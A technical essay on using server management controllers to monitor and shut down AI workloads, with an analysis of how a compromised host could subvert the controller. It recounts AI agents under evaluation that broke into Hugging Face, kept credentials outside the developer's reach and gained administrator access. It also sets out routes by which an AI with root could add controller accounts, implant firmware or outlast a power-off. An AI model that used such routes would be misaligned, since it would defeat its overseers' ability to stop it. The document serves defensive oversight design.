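The sampling rate could determine whether this works. The tracker that Kimpson and colleagues built performed well with two readings a second, but at one reading a second its detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging the power over a full second was about as damaging. *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster* (2023) explains that ordinary power readings from a controller are instantaneous and miss what happens between them. It also describes an extension called HDEEM, which adds sensors to the power lines and lets the controller collect up to 8,000 samples a second. The limitation is therefore not fundamental, but most servers have nothing like HDEEM.

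Rahman and Tajdari's method may transfer better, since it relies partly on average levels and needs only one reading a second. Operators already collect similar data at a slower rate. *Run your HPC jobs in Eco-Mode* (2024) used power readings for each node of a supercomputer, collected from the node's management controller over IPMI. Ganglia, a separate tool that normally runs on the host, recorded the energy use of each GPU. A classifier using only the controller's readings could probably tell a busy host from an idle one, and perhaps training from inference, but nobody seems to have published accuracy figures for one.

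A more serious limitation is that the labels "training" and "inference" are nearly useless for finding out what a model is doing with its tools. An AI system that answers customers' emails and one that breaks into another company's network are both running inference, and there is no reason to expect their power draw to distinguish them. The labels are useful when the rule is about training, for instance when a host reserved for inference begins to train a model.

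### Watching 12,500 screens

Even if every screen were accurate, there would be too many for one person to follow. A developer with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a host, has 12,500 hosts, and most of their screens would show only a login prompt. An operator who looks at each screen for five seconds needs 62,500 seconds, or about 17 hours of continuous work, to see them all once. A warning that stays on one screen for ten minutes has roughly a 1% chance of being there when the operator looks. To see every screen once a minute, the developer would need more than 1,000 people on duty at all times.

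Software can monitor the hosts. At 15 kilobytes per image, the size in James's early prototype, collecting one image from each host every five seconds would take about 300 megabits per second in total, which one ordinary network link can easily carry. A program could recognise the text of a kernel panic, a missing video signal, or a screen that changed when nobody was supposed to be using it. It could search serial text with even less computation, and flag a hot processor or a failed fan within seconds. For maintenance, this is clearly better than having people watch screens.

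Software would best detect a compromised host by comparing evidence from different sources. Suppose the screen shows a login prompt and the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to hosts) lists the host as idle, but the power supplies report nearly full load. This mismatch shows that something is wrong, and an intruder can't remove it by changing what the screen displays. Petrie and Aarne recommend power measurements as a cross-check on other readings for much the same reason. A program can make this comparison for all 12,500 hosts at once, and it needs only a rough power figure, less detailed than the readings the training detectors use.

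False alarms would limit more ambitious uses. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled about 3% of non-training cases as training. If that rate held across 100,000 accelerators that were all running permitted inference, the software would flag about 3,000 of them at any given time. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real training. Kimpson and colleagues got a much lower rate, about one or two false alarms per thousand days of observation, by accumulating evidence over many five-minute windows. This takes time, and after an hour their test had flagged only 44% of runs that used their strongest disguise.

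Comparing sources also fails if the host is supposed to be busy. Suppose an AI system has permission to run on a host and uses its tools for something its developer would forbid. The screen shows the usual prompt, the scheduler lists the right job, the power draw is normal for inference, and all of these readings are accurate. The software would have to read the prompts and tool calls to notice the misuse, either from logs the host writes or from a monitor on the accelerator's data path.

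## What an operator can do through the channel

The third premise is that an operator's commands take effect without the host's help. Whether this is true depends on the command. Keystrokes and graceful shutdowns need a working operating system. A diagnostic interrupt needs a small part of the kernel, and booting from a virtual disk needs the host's startup firmware. A forced reset or forced power-off needs only circuitry on the board, and a switched power strip can cut power without relying on any part of the server.

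### Keystrokes and graceful shutdown

A key press through the remote console does nothing until software on the host reads it, so a shutdown command typed there is about as reliable as one sent over SSH. Linux's "magic SysRq" key combinations are a partial exception because the kernel handles them directly. They can restart a machine whose ordinary programs have frozen, but an administrator or an intruder who controls the kernel can turn them off.

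A graceful shutdown gives programs time to save their files before the power goes off. The controller relies on the operating system to do this. According to Dell's *Chassis control command implementation*, part of the manual for an older server, the controller only sends a power-button signal, like a brief press on the front panel. The operating system then responds as its administrator has configured it to, and Linux can be set to ignore the button. openUBMC's *Chassis Control*, which documents an open-source controller firmware, describes another method from IPMI, in which the controller simulates fatal overheating. The operating system detects this through ACPI, the standard interface for power events, and shuts down. Controllers don't have to offer this method, and it still needs the operating system to respond.

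A graceful shutdown also warns an intruder who has compromised the host. The intruder could then delete logs while the host appears to shut down normally. An operator who suspects a compromise should probably skip the graceful shutdown.

### The diagnostic interrupt

An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor leave its current work and run a short kernel routine called a handler. The kernel can postpone most interrupts, but not the non-maskable interrupt (NMI). According to openUBMC, the controller sends its diagnostic interrupt directly to the processors, usually to make the operating system write a diagnostic dump, a copy of memory for later study. On a frozen host, this dump may be the only way to find out what went wrong.

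The memory dump depends on the operating system. Someone must have set up the dump software and reserved space for it, and the interrupt handler has to work. The processor can't ignore the interrupt, but an intruder who controls the kernel can install a handler that does nothing or leaves the relevant memory out of the copy.

Even an accurate memory dump normally covers the host's main memory but not the accelerators' memory, where the model is. Dumping is also slow: copying 2 terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes, although administrators usually leave out unused memory to shorten this.

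### Repair from a virtual disk

To repair a host whose installed system won't start, the operator attaches a disk image as a virtual device, selects it as the boot source and resets the host. In DMTF's data model for servers, the selection applies to one boot or to every boot until the operator cancels it, and it leaves the normal boot order unchanged. Virtual devices should take precedence over physical ones of the same type, so the host shouldn't boot from a USB stick left in the server instead.

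The host's startup firmware carries out the selection, so the method works even when the installed operating system is broken or malicious. If an intruder has also altered the firmware, the firmware could ignore the selection, or load the repair system and tamper with it.

Disk encryption limits what the operator can repair. The repair system starts, but without the key it can read only scrambled data from the installed disk. Many servers keep the key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that releases it only if the host has started the expected software. Starting from another disk changes what the chip has recorded, so it withholds the key. The operator then needs a recovery key stored somewhere else, as some administrators did after the CrowdStrike crash. Without that key she can still erase the disk and reinstall, which returns the host to service but destroys any evidence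 on the disk.

Secure Boot can stop the repair system from starting. When it is on, the firmware runs only software whose digital signature matches a trusted key. An ordinary Ubuntu image will start on most servers, but a home-made repair disk won't unless the organisation has signed it and added its own key to the firmware. The operator could turn Secure Boot off in the firmware's setup screens, but the TPM usually records that change too, so the encrypted disk may then stay locked even when she starts the installed system.

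A firmware password may protect the setup screens and, on some machines, the boot menu. An operator who has the password can type it through the remote console.

These protections matter because someone with console access can often get into an unprotected host without its password. An owner can keep them and still make repairs possible by signing a repair image in advance, storing the recovery keys outside the cluster, and testing the whole procedure on a few hosts.

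### Forced power-off and the power strip

A forced power-off works like holding down a computer's power button. Intel's *Event Input Signals and Their Usage*, from the datasheet of a desktop chipset, defines a 4-second press as "an unconditional power down". The chipset times the press itself, so the operating system can't block the shutdown. On the Dell server, the controller simulates this 4-second press. Just after a machine goes to sleep, Intel's chipset waits 9–10 seconds instead, so that someone holding the button to wake the machine doesn't turn it off by mistake.

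In OpenBMC's power-control program, the controller has separate output lines for power and reset, and input lines that show whether the power is good. The program also relies on a feature of ASPEED's AST2500 that passes the physical buttons' signals through the controller chip. On a board wired this way, a technician who presses the front button to bypass the chip may still depend on it.

A reply of "success" doesn't prove that the host is off. openUBMC notes that a controller may send its reply before carrying out the command. OpenBMC's *X86 power control* sets a stricter goal of delivering the requested result or logging an error. In either case, the operator can check the reported power state and then the current drawn at the power strip, a measurement that doesn't depend on the controller being right.

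A host that is off may still have some parts running. DMTF defines "Off" as a state in which components may still have auxiliary power. The controller uses this power, and a network card waiting for a wake-up message may use it too.

A networked power strip also cuts auxiliary power, and it works even when the controller has hung or an intruder has taken it over. Cutting auxiliary power shuts down the controller too, so the operator can no longer monitor the host. AI servers usually have several power supplies, often fed from more than one strip, so she has to switch off every outlet. She should then leave them off, because many servers restart automatically when mains power returns. Some researchers want off-switches inside the accelerators, which would not depend on the controller or the strip.

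### The fifteen Redfish reset types

Redfish gives these commands standard names. DMTF defines fifteen reset types and what each should achieve, but mostly leaves the mechanism to the manufacturer. The right-hand column below gives the usual mechanism on a physical server.

| Reset type | What it does | What it normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| On | Turns the host on | Board circuitry |
| ForceOn | Turns the host on immediately | Board circuitry |
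| ForceOff | Cuts the host's power immediately | Board circuitry |
| ForceRestart | Restarts immediately, without an orderly shutdown | Board circuitry |
| PowerCycle | Cuts and restores power inside the server while mains power stays connected | Board circuitry |
| FullPowerCycle | Imitates unplugging the server and plugging it in again, and may restart the controller too | Power-supply circuitry |
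| GracefulShutdown | Shuts down in an orderly way, then cuts power | Operating system |
| GracefulRestart | Shuts down in an orderly way, then restarts | Operating system |
| PushPowerButton | Imitates a press of the button, with an effect that may depend on the host's state and settings | Usually the operating system |
| Nmi | Sends the diagnostic interrupt, which typically halts the host | Kernel handler |
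| Pause | Stops execution but leaves the power on | Virtual machine system |
| Resume | Continues after a pause | Virtual machine system |
| Suspend | Saves the host's state to disk and cuts power; the next start is a full one | Operating system |
| Hibernate | Saves the host's state to disk and cuts power; the next start is shorter | Operating system |
| Sleep | Keeps the host's state in memory at low power | Operating system |

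"Pause" would be the most useful of these for supervision. It would stop a suspicious workload without losing any work or evidence, and the operator could resume it if the suspicion was wrong. But DMTF says it is typically a feature of the software that runs virtual machines. That software usually runs on the host, so an intruder who controls that software can ignore the command.

A particular server may support only some of the listed operations. DMTF's *DSP0266 1.19.0*, the current Redfish specification, makes many elements optional, and client programs have to find out what each controller offers. Lenovo's *POST* lists eight reset types for its controllers, including "ForceOff", "ForceRestart" and "Nmi" but not "Pause" or "FullPowerCycle".

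Two controllers can also carry out the same command differently. An OpenBMC design document explains that a host reboot used to cycle the power of the whole chassis, and proposes a warm reboot that leaves the power on. Bills's *Update to the new ResetType mapping* then linked "ForceRestart" to the warm reboot and "PowerCycle" to the older kind. If an intruder may have altered the memory of add-in cards, "PowerCycle" is the safer choice, because some cards may keep their memory contents through a warm reboot.

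### What a forced power-off costs

Cutting power to the host destroys evidence in main memory, including the list of running programs, open network connections, encryption keys, and any program that an intruder ran without saving it to disk. The operator can first try to get a memory dump with the diagnostic interrupt, but this takes time, and a compromised host may produce a false dump. The operator can also disable the host's ports on the network switches, which preserves its memory and cuts it off from other machines but leaves the workload running.

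A sudden power-off also loses any work a training run has done since its last checkpoint. A long run saves these checkpoints regularly, each a copy of the model's weights and the other data it needs to continue. Suppose a run uses 16,384 accelerators (2,048 hosts with eight each), saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart. A power-off at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average. With the restart, that is 25 minutes on every accelerator, or about 6,800 accelerator-hours in total. The run should also keep its previous checkpoint until it has finished writing the next one, because a power-off during the write could otherwise leave it with no complete checkpoint.

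Waiting for the next checkpoint saves most of the work but lets the workload run for up to another half hour. That seems reasonable for a host with a suspected hardware fault, but much less so for one that may be attacking another company.

### One host in a synchronous training run

Stopping a host is different from stopping a workload. In the run on 2,048 hosts, the accelerators train one model together. At each step, every accelerator (or group of accelerators) processes a share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. They then combine their results, and each applies the same update. This is called synchronous training because no accelerator can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one.

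If the operator powers off one host, the other 2,047 are soon left waiting for its results. After a time limit, the software reports an error and the job normally stops. A forced power-off of any one host in the job can therefore halt 16,384 accelerators, so the operator doesn't need to know which host is misbehaving.

The halt may not last, because job schedulers can replace a lost host with a spare and restart from the last checkpoint without anyone's approval. Automatic restarts are useful because this run would have almost five accidental interruptions a day at the rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. But the scheduler can't distinguish a deliberate power-off from a broken power supply. To stop the run permanently, the operator also has to cancel the job in the scheduler or keep so many hosts off that the job can't restart.

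A single power-off command does even less to stop fault-tolerant training, the subject of that paper. This kind of training divides the hosts into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. If one group loses a host, the others continue training while that group recovers.

### An agent with processes on other machines

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal through a series of tool calls. The model may run on one server, the program that relays its tool calls on another, and the commands it issues on a third. If the operator powers off the model's server, the next request may go to another server with the same model. If she powers off the server that runs the relay program, that copy of the agent stops, but the processes it started elsewhere continue. For example, a script that the agent scheduled to run every night can keep running without the model.

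Credentials such as passwords and access tokens also stay valid after a power-off, until they expire or someone revokes them. Revoking them means changing accounts, often at another company, which a management controller can't do.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents kept data and credentials in somebody's account at an outside storage service, and ran commands in a container (an isolated software environment) that belonged to another cloud company's customer. Cutting power to an OpenAI server would not have shut down the container or removed the data and credentials from the storage account.

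On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six sets of containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of experimental models mainly responsible. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model, but then found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. As far as the report shows, the models ran on computers under OpenAI's control. Powering off every host that held one would therefore have stopped the agents from making further decisions, but the company needed nine days to find them all.

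Failing to shut down a few hosts matters more for an agent than for a training run. If an operator sends "ForceOff" to all 2,048 hosts and 1% of the controllers don't respond, about 20 hosts stay on. That is far too few to continue the training run at anywhere near its former speed, but one host may be enough to run an agent.

### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

A switch acts only after someone decides to use it. OpenAI dates the attack on Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, OpenAI found that its agents were probably behind it.

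A forced power-off already takes seconds, so a faster switch would have made almost no difference between 11 and 19 July. OpenAI owned the evaluation and could have stopped it at any time, but it didn't know its agents were attacking anyone. Hugging Face ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

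An earlier warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, which it then took offline. It made some repairs and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack. A pause on 27 June might therefore only have delayed the attack, unless the responders had also worked out what the agents were doing. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

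A quicker stop would have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, while people investigated and decided what to do, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined part of this chronology and published their analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July. The account of the alert and the shutdown therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although the company says it hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings.

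OpenAI has since changed the default. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the staff on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. A heartbeat would go further by stopping a machine unless people keep renewing its permission to run. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement after the event, when it knew what to look for.

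A rule to pause when in doubt is easy to follow when a false alarm only interrupts a small evaluation. But each false alarm that interrupts the training run on 2,048 hosts wastes the 6,800 accelerator-hours calculated above. After a few false alarms in a month, a developer would be tempted to give its staff longer than 30 minutes to decide.

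## How a compromised host can interfere with its own management controller

A forced power-off works only while the operator still controls the management controller that carries it out. On many servers with factory settings, a compromised host can probably take over that controller. The host has several connections to it, at least one of which usually requires no password, and researchers have found serious flaws in the others. Owners can close or restrict most of these connections, but that makes the servers harder to run.

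### Why the host can reach the controller at all

Manufacturers have ordinary reasons for providing host interfaces, the connections on the server board through which the host can send commands or data to the controller. When a thousand new servers arrive, each controller needs a network address and a password, and a script running on the hosts can set these quickly. The host's firmware also passes the controller an inventory, which includes information the controller can't measure itself, such as which disks the host found at startup. Administrators often update the controller's firmware from the host because they already have tools for running a command on every host. If the controller has a watchdog, the host restarts the watchdog's timer through a host interface.

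All of these uses depend on the assumption that whoever has administrator rights on the host (the "root" account on Linux) works for the server's owner. That is reasonable when one team runs both computers and nobody has broken in, but not for supervision, where the operator is preparing for the case in which an intruder or an AI system has root.

### The local command interface

On many servers, the host sends IPMI commands to the controller over a link called KCS ("keyboard controller style"). A program on the host writes a command into a register one byte at a time, and the controller reads it, carries it out and writes a reply. Some commands are harmless, such as reading a temperature, but others add an account to the controller, change its network address, clear its event log or restart it. The controller requires a login before accepting these commands over the network, but normally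 not over KCS, where it relies on the host operating system to restrict access to root.

*PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed that on one Supermicro board, the combination of this missing login, weak firmware checks and shared wiring let software on the host endanger the processor. Supermicro told Chen and Oswald that its next generation of boards prevents this by filtering the commands involved and checking the controller's firmware at startup.

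A more general fix is to restrict the link once setup is complete. OpenBMC can limit the host to a list of permitted commands, and some manufacturers' firmware has similar settings. A sensible list would let the host read sensors and restart the watchdog timer, but not change accounts, network settings or firmware. Only someone on the management network should be able to lift the restriction; otherwise, anyone with root on the host could remove it. Closing the link completely is safer but disables the controller's watchdog, which is one of the better ways to detect a frozen host. Even with only the permitted commands, a compromised host can appear healthy by continuing to restart the timer.

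### The internal Redfish link

Redfish commands are web requests, so the host needs a network connection to send them to the controller. Many controllers provide one by presenting a USB network adapter to the host, which creates a private network between the two. The virtual adapter from American Megatrends (AMI) in the DGX B200's hardware listing is probably one of these. Software on the host can then send the same requests as an operator on the management network. The software should have to log in first, although DMTF's standard for the link includes an option for the controller to give the host a temporary account automatically. The owner can disable this option or limit what the account may do.

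In 2025, a flaw in AMI's firmware let attackers bypass authentication remotely through the Redfish host interface, according to *CVE-2024-54085*, its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The firmware treated internal requests as already authenticated, and an attacker could disguise other requests as internal ones, according to Network World. This exception for the host therefore weakened the login on the management network as well.

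Makers that use AMI's controller firmware include Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA, according to SecurityWeek. However, Eclypsium, the firmware-security company that discovered the flaw, had confirmed it only on servers from HPE, Asus, Asrock and Lenovo. The confirmed servers include HPE's Cray XD670, which Network World describes as a system for AI and high-performance computing.

Eclypsium found the flaw while extending its work on a similar one from 2023. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that the patch for the older flaw had worked, but a new way to bypass the login had appeared. The Hacker News (2025) lists seven earlier flaws in the same firmware since December 2022. According to Eclypsium, the research behind them drew on information leaked in a ransomware incident in the supply chain, so criminals may have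 studied the same material.

AMI released a patch for the flaw in March 2025, but each server maker then had to build it into its own firmware. HPE did so the same month and Lenovo on 17 April, while Asus took longer for some of its boards. On 25 June, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities with known attacks and set a deadline of 16 July for fixing it. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* points out that the catalogue had never before included a flaw in a management controller. The listing is good evidence that someone has attacked controllers in practice, but much weaker evidence that the attacks came from compromised hosts, because the entry gives no details and the intruders may have come over the network.

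### Bridges into the controller's memory

A request over KCS or Redfish passes through software on the controller, which could reject it. A memory bridge is circuitry that bypasses this software and lets the host's processor directly read and write addresses inside the controller chip, including the controller's memory.

ASPEED built several of these bridges into its AST2400 and AST2500 chips so that developers could recover a controller while writing its firmware, and so that the host could operate a chip that has no firmware of its own. This is safe only if the finished server's firmware closes the bridges it doesn't need. Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues (2019), in *CVE-2019-6260*, reported that several bridges were open at every cold start, and that the problem affected OpenBMC, AMI's firmware and Supermicro's. An intruder with root on the host could read the controller's memory,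 replace its firmware, or stop it until someone disconnected the mains power. Supermicro acknowledged the flaw in *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* and listed affected boards from its X10 and X11 generations.

There was some debate about whether to classify the flaw as local or remote. Jeffery and colleagues explained that the answer depends on whether the connection between the host and its controller counts as a network. This hardly matters for ordinary maintenance, but supervision only makes sense if the host and controller are separate computers, so a supervisor should treat the connection as a network with a possible attacker at the other end.

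To repair the flaw, the controller's firmware has to close the bridges, and on some platforms the host's firmware needs changes too. Fully closing one bridge also stops the host from configuring its serial ports and some of its wake-up signals, so OpenBMC made the repair optional, and the maintainers of each server platform had to enable it. A buyer who knows only that a server runs OpenBMC can't tell whether its bridges are closed.

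IBM wrote a program that checks for open bridges and planned to publish it so that manufacturers could use it in their tests. The disclosure is based on an investigation of only the two chips. Current AI servers probably have newer ASPEED chips, so their owners should ask the manufacturer about open bridges or test one server of each model.

### Firmware updates that start on the host

To update a controller from the host, an administrator runs the manufacturer's tool, which passes the new firmware to the controller over one of the host interfaces. The controller writes the firmware to its own storage chip. The update can be safe even on a compromised host if the controller verifies the file properly. The manufacturer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the firmware, and signs it with a private key. The controller computes the hash again and verifies the signature with the matching public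 key. If anything in the signed part of the file has changed, the two hashes differ and the controller rejects the update. An intruder without the private key can then install only firmware that the manufacturer signed.

Supermicro needed three attempts to get this firmware check right. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits Alexander Tereshkin, of NVIDIA's offensive security research team, with finding three flaws in the check. One of them, CVE-2024-10237, let modified firmware pass as genuine. Ivanov (2025) explained in *Broken Trust* that the controller relied on a table inside the uploaded file to determine which parts to check.

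Supermicro took more than a year to fix what Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, calls a single issue. It released its first repair in January 2025. Ivanov's team at the security company Binarly bypassed that repair and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro repaired both, and Binarly bypassed those repairs too. Ivanov then reviewed the third set of repairs, from January 2026, on two boards and concluded that they work.

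These flaws alone would not have let a compromised host take over its controller. The severity score in Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for the last two assumes an attacker who already has high privileges, and root on the host doesn't automatically include administrator rights on the controller. But a host with an unrestricted KCS link can gain those rights by adding an account. Supermicro knew of no malicious use when it published either notice. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* is the official record for one of the September 2025 flaws. CISA's assessment in that record also lists no exploitation, but it rates the technical impact as "total".

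Ivanov still had two concerns about the final version. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and on one of the boards the new check runs in the controller's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with root on the controller might bypass it.

### Four kinds of harm

A compromised host could block the channel by repeatedly restarting the controller, changing its network address or corrupting its firmware. The operator would lose the remote view of the host's screen and get no reply to a "ForceOff" command. A program that contacts every controller once a minute would quickly detect the failure, but a blocked controller looks much like one with an ordinary fault, so staff may treat it as a routine repair. Staff can still turn the host off at a networked power strip.

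A compromised host can also record what operators type in the remote console without touching the controller, because those keystrokes are sent to the host. An intruder with access to the controller's memory or firmware could capture the operator's password for the controller as well. If the same password works on thousands of other controllers, one compromised host can expose all of them. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists a unique password for each controller among its security features.

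Changes to the controller's settings or accounts can remain after the host operating system is reinstalled, because the controller keeps them in its own storage. An intruder who has lost access to the host could log in to the controller weeks later and use the virtual disk to get back in. A program can detect such changes by comparing each controller's accounts and settings with an approved copy, as long as the firmware reporting them is genuine.

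The most serious harm a compromised host can do to its controller is to replace the firmware. Altered firmware could record passwords or send the operator false information about the host, such as reporting that it is off while it is still running. It could also interfere with its own removal, as iLOBleed did. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz described this implant in HP's iLO 4 controllers in December 2021. iLOBleed repeatedly erased the host's disks. When an administrator tried to update the controller, the implant blocked the update but displayed the new version number as if the update had succeeded. The login page revealed the deception because its design didn't match that version.

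Amnpardaz could not establish how the implant got in, but considered both the network and the host possible routes. The case is strong evidence that malicious firmware can survive in a controller, but it doesn't show that a host put it there.

In a 2019 study called Cloudborne, Eclypsium tested whether changes to a server's management controller persist after a customer returns the server. It rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, a physical machine with no virtual machine layer between the customer and the hardware. It changed a single bit in the controller's firmware, added an account to the controller and returned the server. When it rented the same machine again, the account was gone but the altered bit remained. The change was harmless, but malicious firmware could have reached the next customer in the same way. IBM responded by reinstalling the controller firmware, erasing the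 logs and changing the passwords on such servers between customers.

Jeffery and colleagues raised the same concern about rented servers, where the customer has root on the host but probably isn't supposed to have access to the controller. An AI developer that rents bare-metal GPU servers therefore depends on the provider to clean the controllers properly between customers. Otherwise, a previous customer's firmware could be running the channel that the developer's staff use for supervision.

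### What an AI workload would need first

Whether an AI workload's commands can reach a host interface depends on where they run and with what rights.

A workload running in a container normally has no access to the KCS link or the internal Redfish adapter, so it would have to gain control of the host before it could use either one, for instance through a kernel flaw or a stolen administrator password. Administrators can undo this protection by running the container in "privileged" mode, which exposes most of the host's devices, or by letting it share the host's network connections, which may expose the Redfish link. Both settings are convenient for monitoring tools and fast networking, so an AI host may well use them.

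A virtual machine usually provides a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel and mostly emulated hardware. A workload with root inside the virtual machine still has no host interface to the management controller unless it escapes the virtual machine or gains control of the host some other way. Direct access to a GPU weakens this barrier somewhat, since many GPUs also report temperatures and other data to the controller, but no published attack seems to have used this route.

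On bare metal, a workload with root may have immediate access to the host interfaces. A developer might give an agent root so that it can install drivers or find out why a training job is slow. The agent can then add a controller account with an ordinary administration command, without exploiting a security flaw. It could also do damage unintentionally, for example by restarting a controller to clear an error message while an operator is relying on the remote console.

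In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to cloud systems. That isn't the same as root on a physical host and doesn't by itself expose a management controller. Still, developers take a risk if they assume an agent will never get administrator rights.

### Restricting the host

In *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack*, a group from four US national laboratories (Allen, Jacobsen and Roman, 2020) argued that on supercomputers, only the out-of-band side should be able to change the firmware and settings of the controller and the host's startup firmware. The host should have read-only access or none, and this rule should hold even against users with elevated privileges. The group also recommended running user-supplied containers without privileges, since a computing centre can't know where their contents came from.

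Allen and colleagues also propose that the controller deliver startup files and credentials to the host in one direction only, so that software on the host, even with root access, could not fetch other files from the management network. Their paper is a design proposal with no test of this rule, so it doesn't show how much trouble the rule would cause in daily use.

Most of that trouble would probably come at the start. Setup and firmware updates would have to go through the management network, so that network would have to work before anyone could configure the first host. Writing the scripts once is little work for a developer with 12,500 hosts. The watchdog is harder to handle, because restarting its timer is a write command. An owner could allow only that command, or have another machine check for regular messages from the host over the ordinary network.

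Restrictions on commands do nothing about memory bridges, so an owner has to check both.

### Signatures, roots of trust and recovery

Even when the signature check is sound, an intruder can misuse the features of the genuine firmware, and may also be able to install an older signed version with a known flaw. In 2025, Ivanov could install such a version on one of the Supermicro boards, but the January 2026 fix prevents this.

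A root of trust is a chip or circuit that checks firmware before the firmware runs and can't be altered by it. It may be part of the controller chip or a separate component. It normally checks the bootloader, the small program that starts first. The bootloader then checks the kernel, which may check the other programs. If one of these checks is missing, modified software can run from that point on. On a Supermicro board advertised as having a root of trust, Ivanov found that startup checks covered only the bootloader, so a modified kernel that had got past the update check ran normally.

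NIST combined these measures in its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* of 2018, also known as SP 800-193. The guidelines cover the firmware of many parts of a computer and ask for three abilities:

- **Protect:** only authenticated updates can change the firmware, and nothing on the host can bypass that process.
- **Detect:** a mechanism that the firmware can't alter discovers unauthorised changes.
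- **Recover:** the device can restore its firmware and important settings from a protected source.

Recovery would have mattered most against iLOBleed, because the administrators were relying on infected firmware to replace itself. A separate root of trust could have detected the modified firmware before it started, regardless of the version number it displayed, and restored a clean copy.

The scheme is weaker against changes that exist only in memory, because it usually detects tampering when the controller starts, and a controller can run for months without restarting. If an intruder uses a memory bridge to alter the running software but leaves the stored firmware alone, the controller will pass its next startup check. Restarting removes the change, but the intruder can make it again if he still controls the host and the bridge is still open. Extra accounts are a separate problem because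 they are settings, which the firmware signature does not cover.

Attestation helps an owner apply these checks to a whole cluster. Each device reports what firmware it started, and a central service compares the report with an approved list. Allen and colleagues wanted every host to do this, and Supermicro offers a version that covers hardware and firmware. The report has to come from a root of trust, because infected firmware could send the expected values. Like the startup check, the report normally describes what the device loaded, not what has happened in memory since.

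If an intruder or an AI system has had root on a host with unrestricted interfaces, the operator should assume that the controller is compromised too, so reinstalling only the host operating system isn't enough. Before reinstalling it, the operator should cut the power at the strip, restore the controller's firmware by a method that doesn't depend on the host or the old firmware, and reset the controller's accounts and settings. On servers with a plug-in controller module, the operator could replace the module instead. At an hour per server, one technician would need about twelve working weeks to recover 500 hosts. Automatic recovery from a root of trust could reduce that to a few hours, so it is worth asking for before buying the servers.

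## Who else can reach the controller over the network

A management controller has its own network address, so an intruder can attack it without first getting into its host. Anyone who can send traffic to that address can try to log in. The fifth premise is that only authorised operators succeed, but studies by NVIDIA and two security companies, Lava and runZero, found many controllers where unauthorised people could log in too.

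### What one login controls

*The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (Schneier, 2013) relays a warning that a controller has nearly complete control over its server's hardware, and that almost nobody can see what it is doing. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a set of slides by runZero's co-founder, shows that a single login still gives access to all the channel's functions, from the keyboard to the power switch. HPE's iLO 4 controllers can also read part of the host's main memory without the operating system noticing, which can help intruders. In 2019, however, researchers used this feature to recover encryption keys from a host that the NotPetya malware had locked.

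NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's offensive security team got from the controller to the host. The team reverse-engineered AMI's controller firmware, found 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for nine. Some flaws exposed user names or stored passwords, and one memory error let an attacker run code on the controller before logging in. With full access to the controller, the team opened the remote console, changed the host's startup settings and got a command line on the host without the host's password.

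Secure Boot was off on that host. NVIDIA notes that if it had been on, an intruder could have turned it off in the firmware's setup screens, unless a password protected them. The team also found that the controller could write directly to the chip that stores the host's firmware settings, and disabled Secure Boot that way. A firmware password may therefore stop an intruder who has only the remote console, but not one who has full control of the controller.

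### From one controller to the others

A compromised host that can send traffic to the management network can attack the controllers of other hosts. A firewall may block this direct route, but the host's own controller is also connected to that network. An intruder who takes over this controller through the server board can attack the others from there. runZero, which sells software for finding and assessing devices on networks, warns that the flaws it found may let attackers bypass the separation between networks.

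A controller that shares a network port with its host is also on the host's network. Whoever wrote the access rules for that port probably considered only the server. On many servers, an administrator can switch the controller to a different port with one command, so a dedicated cable doesn't prove that the controller uses it. Kerner, who covered Moore's research for Network World, explains that a controller may also pick up a new address on the wrong network after its settings reset. Moore thinks such mistakes put many controllers on the public internet.

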